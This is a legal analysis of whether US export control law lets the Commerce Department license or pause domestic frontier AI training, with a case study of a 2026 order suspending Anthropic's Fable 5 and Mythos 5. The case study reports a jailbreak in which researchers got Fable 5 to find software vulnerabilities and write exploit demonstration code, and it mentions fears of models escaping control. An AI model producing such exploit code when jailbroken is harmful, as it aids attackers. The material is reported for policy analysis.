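This was a modest claim. They set out to list every semi-plausible authority and did not estimate whether any would survive a lawsuit. The two examples they discussed were about publication: whether BIS could forbid a developer to release a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons, and whether it could require a license to post certain weights online. They did not explain how training a model that stays inside the company would count as support for a weapon.

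Since then, writers on AI and national security have mostly addressed other questions. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) discusses ECRA as one of the President's powers to control foreign access to AI. In a June 2026 conversation with Rozenshtein, two of the Institute's authors, Winter and Bullock, discussed their argument that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI competently and avoid locking in detailed rules too early (*Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, 2026). This is consistent with their 2024 view, but the well-staffed testing agency they have in mind would be a better basis for licensing than section 744.6.

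Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, come closest to addressing domestic training. They read section 744.6 as covering any service, in the United States or anywhere else, that a US person knows may help with biological weapons. They ask whether an American who tests a model, and gets it to describe steps toward such a weapon, might be breaking the rule. They think the answer should be no, because creating or testing AI systems for evaluation is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm this.

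### The argument in four premises

At its best, the argument for requiring a license in the domestic training case goes like this:

1. Training a general frontier model is an activity "relating to specific" weapons, because the training that teaches it chemistry and biology also makes it able to help with chemical and biological weapons.
2. The developer knows that the run may assist or benefit someone's work on such a weapon.
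3. If the developer does not know this, BIS can send it a notice that the training "could involve" support, and its knowledge no longer matters.
4. The license requirement can apply to the training itself, before the model has helped anyone.

BIS doesn't need both premises 2 and 3, because a notice takes the place of knowledge. The argument also assumes that the weapons entries cover either purely domestic weapons or the risk that weapons will spread abroad. The first reading is probably wrong and the second is untested. Even if BIS is right about one of these readings, the premises have problems of their own.

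The argument relies mainly on chemical and biological weapons. The missile entry covers only listed foreign countries, and a nuclear weapon requires materials and facilities that a model can't provide.

### What "relating to specific" requires

In the U.S. Code, the word "specific" comes just before the list of six subjects and applies to all of them. The President must control activities relating to specific missiles, specific chemical or biological weapons, and so on. Congress did not define the word, and there are at least three ways to read it:

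- *As an introduction to the list*, meaning roughly "the following." An activity would then only have to relate to chemical weapons as a subject.
- *As an instruction to BIS to specify.* BIS would decide which missiles or intelligence services to cover, as it does when it defines missiles by their range and payload.
- *As a requirement for an actual weapon or project.* The activity would have to relate to a weapon that somebody has, is making or is planning to make.

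If "specific" only introduces the list, it adds nothing, because "relating to missiles" would mean the same thing. Courts usually try to avoid reading a word as redundant. The reading that BIS must specify the weapons fits missiles and intelligence services quite well. But BIS has never singled out particular chemical or biological weapons, and if it can meet the requirement by specifying "all of them," the word again adds almost nothing.

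Requiring an actual weapon or project makes the most sense. "Relating to" chemical weapons could describe the work of a historian of gas warfare or a museum curator who displays an old shell, so Congress had a good reason to add a limiting word. This reading also fits how the power is normally used. The bookkeeper in Chicago needed a license only once she knew that her client had a missile project.

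The requirement of a specific weapon is not very demanding. The weapon does not have to exist yet, because Congress also covered support for design, which happens before a weapon is built. BIS also should not have to know the project's name or address. If an accountant finds a plan for producing nerve agent in a client's files, his work for that client relates to a specific weapon even if he doesn't know where the client will make it.

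Congress took a similar approach in criminal law. Under *18 USC 832*, a person can go to prison for up to 20 years for knowingly giving material support to a foreign terrorist power's weapons-of-mass-destruction program. The offense does not include the word "specific", but the support must still go to a program.

BIS could reasonably reply that section 4813 of the U.S. Code is a separate and broader power. In that section, Congress requires licenses for "other activities that may support" the design, development or production of the listed weapons, without using the word "specific." When BIS paraphrased the two sections in its 2021 rule, it put "specific" before the weapons for section 4812, but wrote of "specific activities" in connection with weapons for section 4813.

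But the license requirement in section 4813 begins with the words "in furtherance of section 4812(a)," so it seems to implement the power in section 4812 rather than replace it. BIS would also gain less than it seems from ignoring "specific," because an activity can support the design of a weapon only if somebody is designing one.

It is perhaps 75 percent likely that "specific" requires an actual weapon or project, known or unknown. A general training run does not relate to one just because its model will be good at chemistry.

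BIS would have a weak case if it argued only that someone is probably trying to make a biological weapon and that the model relates to that person's project. A manufacturer of laboratory pipettes could be equally certain that someone is trying, but nobody thinks that making pipettes relates to a specific weapon. BIS would have a stronger case if it had intelligence about a particular group that was trying to use American models. That would identify a specific project, but BIS would still have to show how this training run relates to it.

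### What the developer knows

Developers publish a good deal of evidence about what their models can do. They usually release a major new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Bloomfield and colleagues report that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological expertise. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues thought frontier models probably still lacked critical weaponization skills but might acquire them soon. Models have improved a great deal since then.

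Outside testing suggests the same. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapons or equipment. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. It also has not published the categories, so the tests may be weak evidence about chemical and biological weapons.

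A frontier developer therefore can't plausibly claim not to know that its next model will contain a lot of dangerous scientific knowledge. If its last model gave serious help in tests, the developer should expect the same from a larger one, and it can test unfinished versions during the training run. BIS would first ask for the developer's system cards and internal test results.

These documents describe what the model can do, but the regulation requires knowledge that the work may help an actual weapons effort. According to Compliance & Enforcement, the "high probability" standard has been part of US law on foreign bribery since 1988, where it catches companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid learning the details. The blog sums up the test as what the company really thought was happening. An executive who pays a huge commission to a minister's cousin knows quite well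 what is happening, whereas a developer could honestly say it thought it was training a general model that a few people might try to misuse if they got access to it.

System cards may also be weaker evidence than they sound. A developer could write that it "cannot rule out" that its model would help a trained biologist make a weapon, and add safeguards as a precaution, even if it thought the chance was only 5 percent. BIS would need other evidence of what the company's staff believed.

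If a developer sells access to 100 million people, at least one person with terrible intentions will almost certainly learn something useful. But this puts the developer in the same position as the chemistry teacher, who doesn't need a license either.

Training a model domestically involves no customers. The only people who might benefit are employees and thieves, and having a model stolen probably doesn't count as supporting the thief. BIS could reply that no company would spend billions of dollars on a model and never release it, so it can assume that a release will follow. That is a fair inference about most companies, but it implies that any help to a weapon-maker would come from the release rather than the training.

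One drawback of using system cards as evidence of knowledge is that the developers that test most carefully and publish most would be the easiest to regulate. Under the EAR, a company cannot skip tests to avoid learning the answer, but section 744.6 does not require it to publish the results. Bloomfield and colleagues note that OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were already among the regulatory obstacles to safety testing, and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

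### What a notice can replace

BIS's claim that it can drop the knowledge requirement for developers is much stronger. Congress put no such requirement in the weapons provisions of section 4813. BIS added it by regulation and can presumably remove it for particular activities, as it did for Chinese chip factories in 2022.

A developer might object that the eCFR's definition of support covers only work "you know" may help a listed end use, so BIS can't send a notice about unknowing help. That reading would leave BIS with almost no use for notices, because a person who already has that knowledge needs a license with or without one.

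A better objection is that BIS appears to have significantly expanded the power Congress granted. In section 4813(e) of the U.S. Code, Congress let Commerce notify US persons that they need a license if an activity "involves" the kinds of support it had described. In section 744.6, BIS allowed itself to do this if the activity "could involve" them.

BIS can partly defend the change. Congress described activities that "may" support a weapon, which already covers possible support. A repair with a 2 percent chance of contributing to a Chinese missile *may* support the missile, so it does involve the kind of activity Congress had in mind, and "could involve" is only a loose way of saying this.

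The defense weakens with each possibility BIS adds. To link domestic training to a weapon, BIS has to suppose that the run could produce a dangerous model, that the company could lose control of the weights or decide to offer access, and that whoever gets the weights or access could be working on a weapon. The 2022 notice also relied on a long series of possibilities, but it concerned real weapons.

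### Requiring a license before anyone gets help

Like a person who helps build a drone for the GRU, a developer could be supporting a weapon before finishing its work. A license requirement would serve little purpose if it applied only after the help had arrived. In its 2021 rule, BIS took the view that Congress wanted licenses for weapons-related activities whether or not they occur in connection with an export, so the developer cannot insist that BIS wait until the model's weights are exported.

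However, the drone builder knows who his customer is before he begins. A developer training a model domestically still has to decide whether anyone outside will ever use it. If the developer decides against that, the training may never help anyone.

Export law can already apply when a trained model is used. A model's answer can be an export if it gives controlled technical information to a foreign user, and Just Security argues that a company that both develops and deploys a model should generally count as the exporter. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that section 744.6 already forbids Americans from using an AI model to develop a biological weapon anywhere in the world. In that example, the forbidden activity is the weapons work, and the model is one of the tools used for it.

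People who want to control training can argue that this is too late. A company may discover how dangerous a model is only after thieves have it. Just Security also notes that models inside a laboratory may be more capable than the public versions and lack their safeguards, so employees could misuse them before any release. These are good reasons for a law about training, and "may support" is broad enough to let BIS act early in some cases. If BIS knew of a weapons project that was likely to get the finished model, it should not have to wait until training ends.

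The objection about timing therefore does not defeat the argument by itself. It matters because, without a known project, only the developer's own future choices connect the early work with later help.

### Five training runs

The argument works better for some models than for others. Suppose first that a company in Texas trains a large general model for writing software. The previous version gave no more information about nerve agents than an undergraduate textbook does, and the company has no reason to expect the new one to be more dangerous. BIS could send a notice only by treating the model's size as a sign of danger, much as it used the number of layers in memory chips in 2022. But BIS had evidence then that advanced chips help weapons designers, and it would have none that this kind of model does. The argument therefore fails at its first premise here, and most training runs are like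 this one.

Suppose the company tests an unfinished model in the third week of the run and finds that it gives a trained biologist serious help with a weapon. The company now knows about the danger, and each further week of training may make it worse. If any general model justifies a notice, this one does, but the company still knows of nobody who is making a weapon. Suppose it then learns that one of its subscribers is the chemist in Ohio, who is using an older model to work on his nerve agent. Answering his questions would be support, if the weapons entries cover him at all. The company has to close his account, but it is hard to see why the training run would still need a license after that.

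A specialized biology model is different because its subject is closer to weapons. Such models predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones. A university group can train one with far less computing power than a frontier model needs, so a threshold based on computing power would miss it. Safeguards are also harder to build. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters on a model's answers suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes that providers check who their users are, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Such checks control access, which suggests that a developer could train the model and still keep it from people who would misuse it.

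The US government has already accepted that a laboratory instrument can matter to weapons because of the AI models its data could train. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) describes January 2025 export controls on two kinds of instruments that produce good data for training AI systems to design biological products, potentially including weapons. But these controls apply to exports and are aimed at countries of concern, so they don't affect an American laboratory that buys the same instrument from an American supplier.

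A biology model would relate to a specific weapon if its developer trained it to make a known group's toxin more stable. A model that predicts the toxicity of proteins for drug companies would not, even though the two models might be technically similar. If a university group plans to publish its work, it could also rely on BIS's policy of not applying the US-person controls to fundamental research.

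Reading BIS's rules too literally would produce odd results for defense research. Suppose a contractor trains a model to help the US government check whether its aging nuclear warheads still work. BIS's list of countries exempt from the nuclear entry, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744*, includes Britain and France but not the United States. Read literally, section 744.6 would require an American to get a BIS license to help with American warheads but not British ones, though other departments' rules would still require permission to help the British.

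The statute's exception for work authorized under other departments' laws should protect the contractor. *42 U.S.C. § 2121* authorizes research on the military uses of atomic energy, and the production of atomic weapons if the President consents at least once a year. The exception in section 744.6 is narrower. It covers work that another department licenses or generally prohibits, and it is not obvious that a government contractor's work qualifies. The eCFR version exempts government employees and some contractors, but only from the military-intelligence entry and one part of the chip notice.

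In 2024, BIS proposed to exclude certain work for the US government from the whole section. Before then, probably nobody had needed to worry about the text, because everyone understood that it was about weapons other than America's own. The proposal does not mean that BIS had been claiming power over American warhead research. Anyone who applies the literal wording to a frontier developer has to explain why it does not also cover a contractor working on American warheads.

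People fear the fifth model because it could carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. Neither danger is on the statute's list or BIS's. BIS could cover loss of control only by arguing that an escaped model might make a biological weapon, which adds another uncertain step to an argument that already has too many. It could cover cyberattacks only if there were a link to a foreign intelligence service.

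A model that is very good at hacking may also be very good at biology, so BIS could base its notice on biology alone, even if it had other concerns. It did something similar in 2022, when it had broad worries about China's military but relied on the entries for weapons of mass destruction. But the developer could easily avoid the restriction by removing the dangerous biology from the training data and showing BIS that the new model was useless for weapons. It could then continue training a model that was as good at hacking as before. ECRA is therefore a poor tool for people whose main concern is losing control of AI, even if the argument about biology succeeds.

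### The notice BIS might send

Suppose BIS decides to try anyway, and chooses the developer whose unfinished model did badly in its own tests. A letter to that company might have the following outline:

1. *Authority.* The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signs the letter and cites section 744.6(c) of the EAR and section 4813(e) of the statute.
2. *Finding.* Further training of the named model could involve support for the design, development or production of biological weapons, for reasons that include the company's own test results.
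3. *Work that needs a license.* The company may not run any computation that changes the model's weights, on its own chips or rented ones. This includes fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. It also may not start a new model above a stated amount of computing power.
4. *Work that does not.* The company may store and secure the copies it has, test them, improve its safeguards and train smaller models.
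5. *Timing.* The requirement begins when the company receives the letter. The company may save the current state of the model so that it can resume later.
6. *Applications.* The company describes its test results, training data, security and plans for access. BIS applies the material-contribution test and may attach conditions to a license.

BIS would need technical help to judge the applications. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, evaluate biological design tools, and BIS could ask the center to evaluate a frontier model too. BIS could also demand information from the developer, because the U.S. Code lets Commerce require from US persons whatever it needs to carry out the act.

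The letter would stop one company's training run within hours. It would cover the company's offices abroad as well as its data centers in Texas. It would not cover work by a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary unless Americans took part or the work involved an export. If the company rents its chips, BIS should also write to the cloud provider. The company's engineers would have to stop working on this model, but one who resigned could start training a similar model at a competitor the next day, because BIS would not have notified the competitor.

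The company's existing models would keep running during the pause, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Foreign developers would be unaffected. The company would also still have the half-trained model and could use it for its own research. If that model is already dangerous, BIS would have to control its use as well. BIS might add "using" to the letter, since it is among the examples in the definition of support, but the company would then need a license even to test the model, unless BIS wrote an exception.

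BIS could treat all developers alike by amending the EAR to set a threshold for everyone, as it did for the chip factories. It should avoid a separate Federal Register notice, because the statute does not mention that method and developers would gain an extra argument.

Most of this letter is easy to write, but the finding is difficult because the company's test results show only what the model can do. They don't show that any particular person is working on a biological weapon, or how that person would get the model. In 2022, BIS could point to China's nuclear weapons and missiles. In the domestic training case, it would have to leave that part of the finding blank or cite a general fear that somebody might try, and the word "specific" makes it very hard for that to be enough.

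BIS's finding would be much stronger if the agency could name someone, such as an employee who was secretly working with a group that wanted to make a nerve agent. But the FBI would presumably arrest him, and the company could then resume training.

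## The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending software against attack. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, and by midnight Anthropic had switched off both versions for every user.

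This is the closest the US government has come to using export law to stop an AI company's work inside the United States. Lutnick used a rule about what foreigners may receive rather than the power over US persons' activities.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to get a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

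Anthropic could comply that evening only by cutting off all users, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not forbidden it to serve, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls compliance "completely impossible" and gives the example of a foreign-born engineer in the San Francisco office. The example is poor because an employer can find out its employees' citizenship, whereas Anthropic's problem was finding out its customers'. The institute argues more convincingly that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

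The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The administration considered the jailbreak more serious. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, it could make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

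On June 26, Lutnick partly eased the order in a second letter. It removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Most people at the listed organizations were presumably Americans, who had never needed a license under the rule, but in practice the list now determined who in the United States could use Mythos 5.

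Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In his third letter, he told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required," according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the license requirement. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future model releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.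 Lutnick did not say what would count as a breach, and he did not promise a hearing beforehand.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

For several days, nobody outside the government and the company could check the order's legal basis. During that time, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly guessed that Commerce had relied on ECRA. It pointed to the power to inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used such letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but the article called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

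According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter instead cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers "emerging and foundational technologies." An interagency process, which must include a public comment period, first identifies technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce then sets controls on "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of those technologies. It can publish regulations or use "interim controls," which Congress said can include informing a person that they need an export license.

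Lutnick's letter closely matches that example, but Commerce does not appear to have taken the first step of publishing a finding that identifies Fable 5, Mythos 5 or similar models. The statute makes interim controls an alternative to publishing regulations, and both apply only to technology that the process has already identified. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that "interim" lets it act before the process finishes.

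Two House members from each party asked about this on June 18 in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because "is informed" letters don't require the sign-off that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letters, but it does not answer the question about identifying the technology.

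Section 4817 has another limit, which commentators seem to have missed. Commerce may not use the section on technology covered by the emergency powers act's bar on controlling "informational materials," such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order, notes that bar but describes it as a limit the EAR lacks. Because Lutnick cited section 4817, opponents could have argued that the limit applied to the order. It is unclear how much this would have helped them, since a model's answers look much like informational materials but its weights look more like software.

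The other provision, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but the firm found no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

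Commerce could partly defend the worldwide scope because the section covers "diversion," and a Russian agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. But a front company could also buy nearly any other product sold in Canada, and "specific exports" is an odd description of all of them. The section's application rules also fit the order badly. An applicant has to tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence end use, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. A Toronto law office that used Fable 5 to draft contracts would have had no such end use to describe.

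Section 4817(b)(1) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of technology, and section 744.22(b) covers the same movements of items, so neither provision is an activity control. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its military-intelligence rules in 2021, it put the restrictions on items and on US persons' support in separate sections, and Lutnick cited the one on items.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

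Both provisions require an export or another transfer, so the order's validity depends on whether Anthropic exports something when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and separated three things the government might be trying to control.

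The first is the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly restrict the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

A model's answer could arguably be an export if it helps a foreigner build a controlled hacking tool, because ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use an item. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, treating answers as exports would avoid the question of whether anyone released the model, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Mayer Brown points out that he also did not say which controlled items the models would help anyone develop. A ban on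 every answer, including recipes and poems, would also depend on Anthropic's filters being unable to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

Access to the running model is the broadest possibility, and the order depended on it for nearly all its effect. The precedents are mostly against Commerce:

- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on these opinions and that they are still on the BIS website.
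- BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something about the technology. A Fable user sees an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.
- The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code, which programmers write, but leaves out object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source.

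The Harvard Law Review essay uses the last of these to answer what is probably Commerce's best argument. Commerce could say that access amounts to a release because it allows distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, which Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay argues that the chance of distillation should not make access a release if the chance of laborious reverse engineering does not make object code one.

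The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can give a foreign company much of what it wanted from the weights. BIS might reasonably decide that its opinions on ordinary cloud software no longer suit a product that can be distilled. That change would be easier to defend if BIS made it openly and gave reasons than if it announced it in a private letter to one company.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS this power, so it evidently doubted that BIS already had it. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns the use of chips, not a model's answers, so it does not resolve the question.

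The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have argued that the EAR do not apply to software it had disseminated widely. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had given the public access to a service but kept the software to itself, so it could hardly claim to have published the model.

Commerce has perhaps a one-in-four chance of being right that ordinary remote use of a model is an export under the current rules. Its case was much stronger for foreign employees who handled the weights, and that part of the order might have survived on its own.

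### The customer that sued

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not go to court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that the order exceeded the authority ECRA grants, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

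The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, ended without a decision on any of these questions. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce therefore never had to defend its reading before a judge, and it has not withdrawn that reading.

### What the order did to training

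The order restricted transferring models but not training them. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of covered conduct: sending a model out of the United States, sending it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. On June 13, a team of Americans at Anthropic could have continued training Fable 5, or started on a larger successor, without a license.

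While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's cooperation. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The training is only weak evidence about the order's limits, because the classifier was a separate system and the government wanted it, so the wording of the letter is better evidence.

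The order's one indirect effect on training was that foreign employees needed a license to handle the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether to study the models or train them further. A similar letter about an unfinished model could badly slow a training run at a company with many foreign researchers. In the domestic training case, all the staff are Americans, so a letter would not have even this effect.

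Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A company with a working nationality check could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, so export rules will have less effect inside the United States as developers get better at these checks.

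A developer told to pause a training run would probably obey as quickly as Anthropic did. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the order was disproportionate, but it complied within hours, at a large cost to its business. It was worth more than $900 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public, so it had a lot to lose from a fight with its regulator. ECRA's limits on judicial review would also have made a lawsuit risky.

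The order also shows how broadly Commerce will interpret rules and statutes. Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries to cut off Canadians, and a statute on exports to cover a service that BIS had for years not treated as an export. An agency willing to do this might also be willing to call training "support." That would be a different kind of expansion, however, because purely domestic training would involve no foreigner. In June, Commerce expanded what counts as an export to a foreigner, and foreigners were using the model.

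### Could section 4817 cover training by itself?

Section 4817 would appeal to anyone who wants to control training because it is about technology in general. BIS would not have to connect a model to a nerve agent or a missile. A frontier model is also a natural example of an emerging technology that is essential to national security.

But section 4817's controls apply only to an "export, reexport, or in-country transfer," and Congress repeated some form of that phrase throughout the section. Training a model in Texas is none of these. BIS might point out that Congress introduced its example of an interim control with "such as," which allows other kinds, but those would still have to be controls on exports or transfers. Congress also told the government to consider how the controls might affect development of the technologies in the United States, which suggests that it saw American research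 as something to protect. The chance that the section covers training with no transfer is probably below 5 percent.

A more formal rule would not help either. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for models in a temporary category on the Commerce Control List. Developers would then know which models worried the government, but they would still need a license only for exports and other transfers.

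The section may be more useful as leverage. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic made promises about future releases, among other things. It could similarly offer a developer continued access to foreign customers in return for a pause in training. This is speculation, since neither the three commitments nor Anthropic's own longer list includes a limit on training. The offer would also work only on a company that wants to sell abroad. A developer that trained a model purely for its own use and had no other overseas business could refuse.

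### Why Commerce may have left section 744.6 aside

Commerce has not explained why it chose these provisions over the activity control in section 744.6, so any explanation is an inference. Section 744.6 would have suited Commerce better in one respect, because it covers services whether or not anything is exported, and answering a customer's questions is a service. BIS could have avoided the argument about remote access by telling Anthropic that serving certain foreign users "could involve" support for military intelligence.

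The government most likely chose an item control because it was worried about foreigners getting the model. Kessler said the decision was based on the risks of "the dissemination of the model," and warned other developers that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit dissemination. An item control is the usual tool for that, and BIS officials regularly write such letters to exporters. If so, the choice is little evidence of whether Commerce thinks section 744.6 covers training, because Commerce was not trying to stop any training.

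The breadth of the order may also have mattered. Section 744.22 mentions diversion, which gave Commerce at least some basis for restricting innocent customers around the world. Section 744.6 doesn't mention diversion, and answering a Canadian lawyer's questions is hard to describe as support for Russian military intelligence. The weapons entries would not have helped either, since the concern was hacking.

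Another possible explanation is that Commerce's lawyers doubted they could regulate Americans' use of a model at all, which would count against the broad reading. If Sacks's account is right, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and withdrawing it would have shut out Americans too. A general power over what US persons do with dangerous models would have let Commerce require that directly. Lutnick instead restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access because of Anthropic's sign-up system. This is modest evidence at best, since officials in a hurry tend to use the form they already have.

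## Would a court accept the broad reading?

Suppose Commerce sends a letter anyway, ordering a Texas company under section 744.6 to stop training an unfinished model because more training could involve support for biological weapons. The letter names no weapons project and no foreigner. The company stops the run and sues.

If a judge only had to decide what ECRA means, the company would probably win, because the weapons entries probably require a foreign element and the word "specific" probably requires an actual weapon or project. But Congress left judges very little power to review what Commerce does under ECRA, so the company could lose even if its reading of the statute is right.

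### What the company could sue over

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision if the agency gave bad reasons, ignored important evidence or went beyond its statute. ECRA exempts Commerce from nearly all of the APA. Civic Source's online copy of the provision, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, lists the excluded parts, including the whole chapter on judicial review. The only exceptions concern the hearings Commerce must hold before imposing civil penalties.

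The exemption would hurt the company badly, because ECRA doesn't let a company sue over a weak explanation. In an ordinary APA suit, the company could point out that BIS's finding identifies nobody who is making a weapon, and a judge might throw out the letter for that reason alone.

Despite the exemption, the company could still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted wholly outside its authority. It could also ignore the letter and wait for the government to prosecute. The exemption limits suits against Commerce, but it shouldn't stop a criminal defendant from arguing that ECRA never required a license. A judge would have to decide what the statute means before anyone went to prison. Defending a prosecution would put the company in its best legal position, but few executives would risk a sentence of up to 20 years.

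### Acting wholly outside the statute

Lawyers call this an *ultra vires* claim, from the Latin for "beyond the powers." The model for such claims is *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 Supreme Court case. Congress had told the National Labor Relations Board not to put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without a vote, and the Court let the professionals challenge the board's decision even though no statute gave them a right to sue.

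The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied this test to ECRA twice in July 2022, and Commerce won both times. In one case, FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges that it carried aircraft parts and equipment to blacklisted organizations. It then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a carrier for aiding violations it didn't know about. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) accepted that FedEx could sue, because ECRA does not rule out all judicial review. But FedEx had to show that Commerce had made an extreme error, such as disobeying an unambiguous command in the statute, and a routine misreading of ECRA would not be enough.

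The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) took an equally strict view in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Texas and a private business had argued that the commission had no authority to license a private site for storing spent nuclear fuel away from a reactor. The Court held that this was only an ordinary dispute about statutory authority presented as an ultra vires claim. It repeated an older description of ultra vires claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and said they can succeed only if the agency went completely beyond the powers Congress gave it and also broke a "specific prohibition" in a statute.

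The Texas company's arguments about "foreign" and "specific" look a lot like an ordinary dispute about statutory authority. They concern how far a grant of power extends, and no sentence in ECRA forbids Commerce to regulate research inside the United States. The closest it comes is the rule that Commerce may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy statement. A judge would hesitate to call this a clear prohibition, even though it sounds like one, because nobody can apply "all" literally.

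The company could reply that its case falls well outside the power. The nuclear commission had claimed authority over private off-site storage for about 50 years, and Commerce had held carriers strictly liable for decades. By contrast, BIS has never publicly required a license for work that involved no export, no foreigner and no known weapon. A judge could well decide that such an order is outside the statute. But the company would still need a specific prohibition, and would have to persuade the judge to infer one from the limits of the list.

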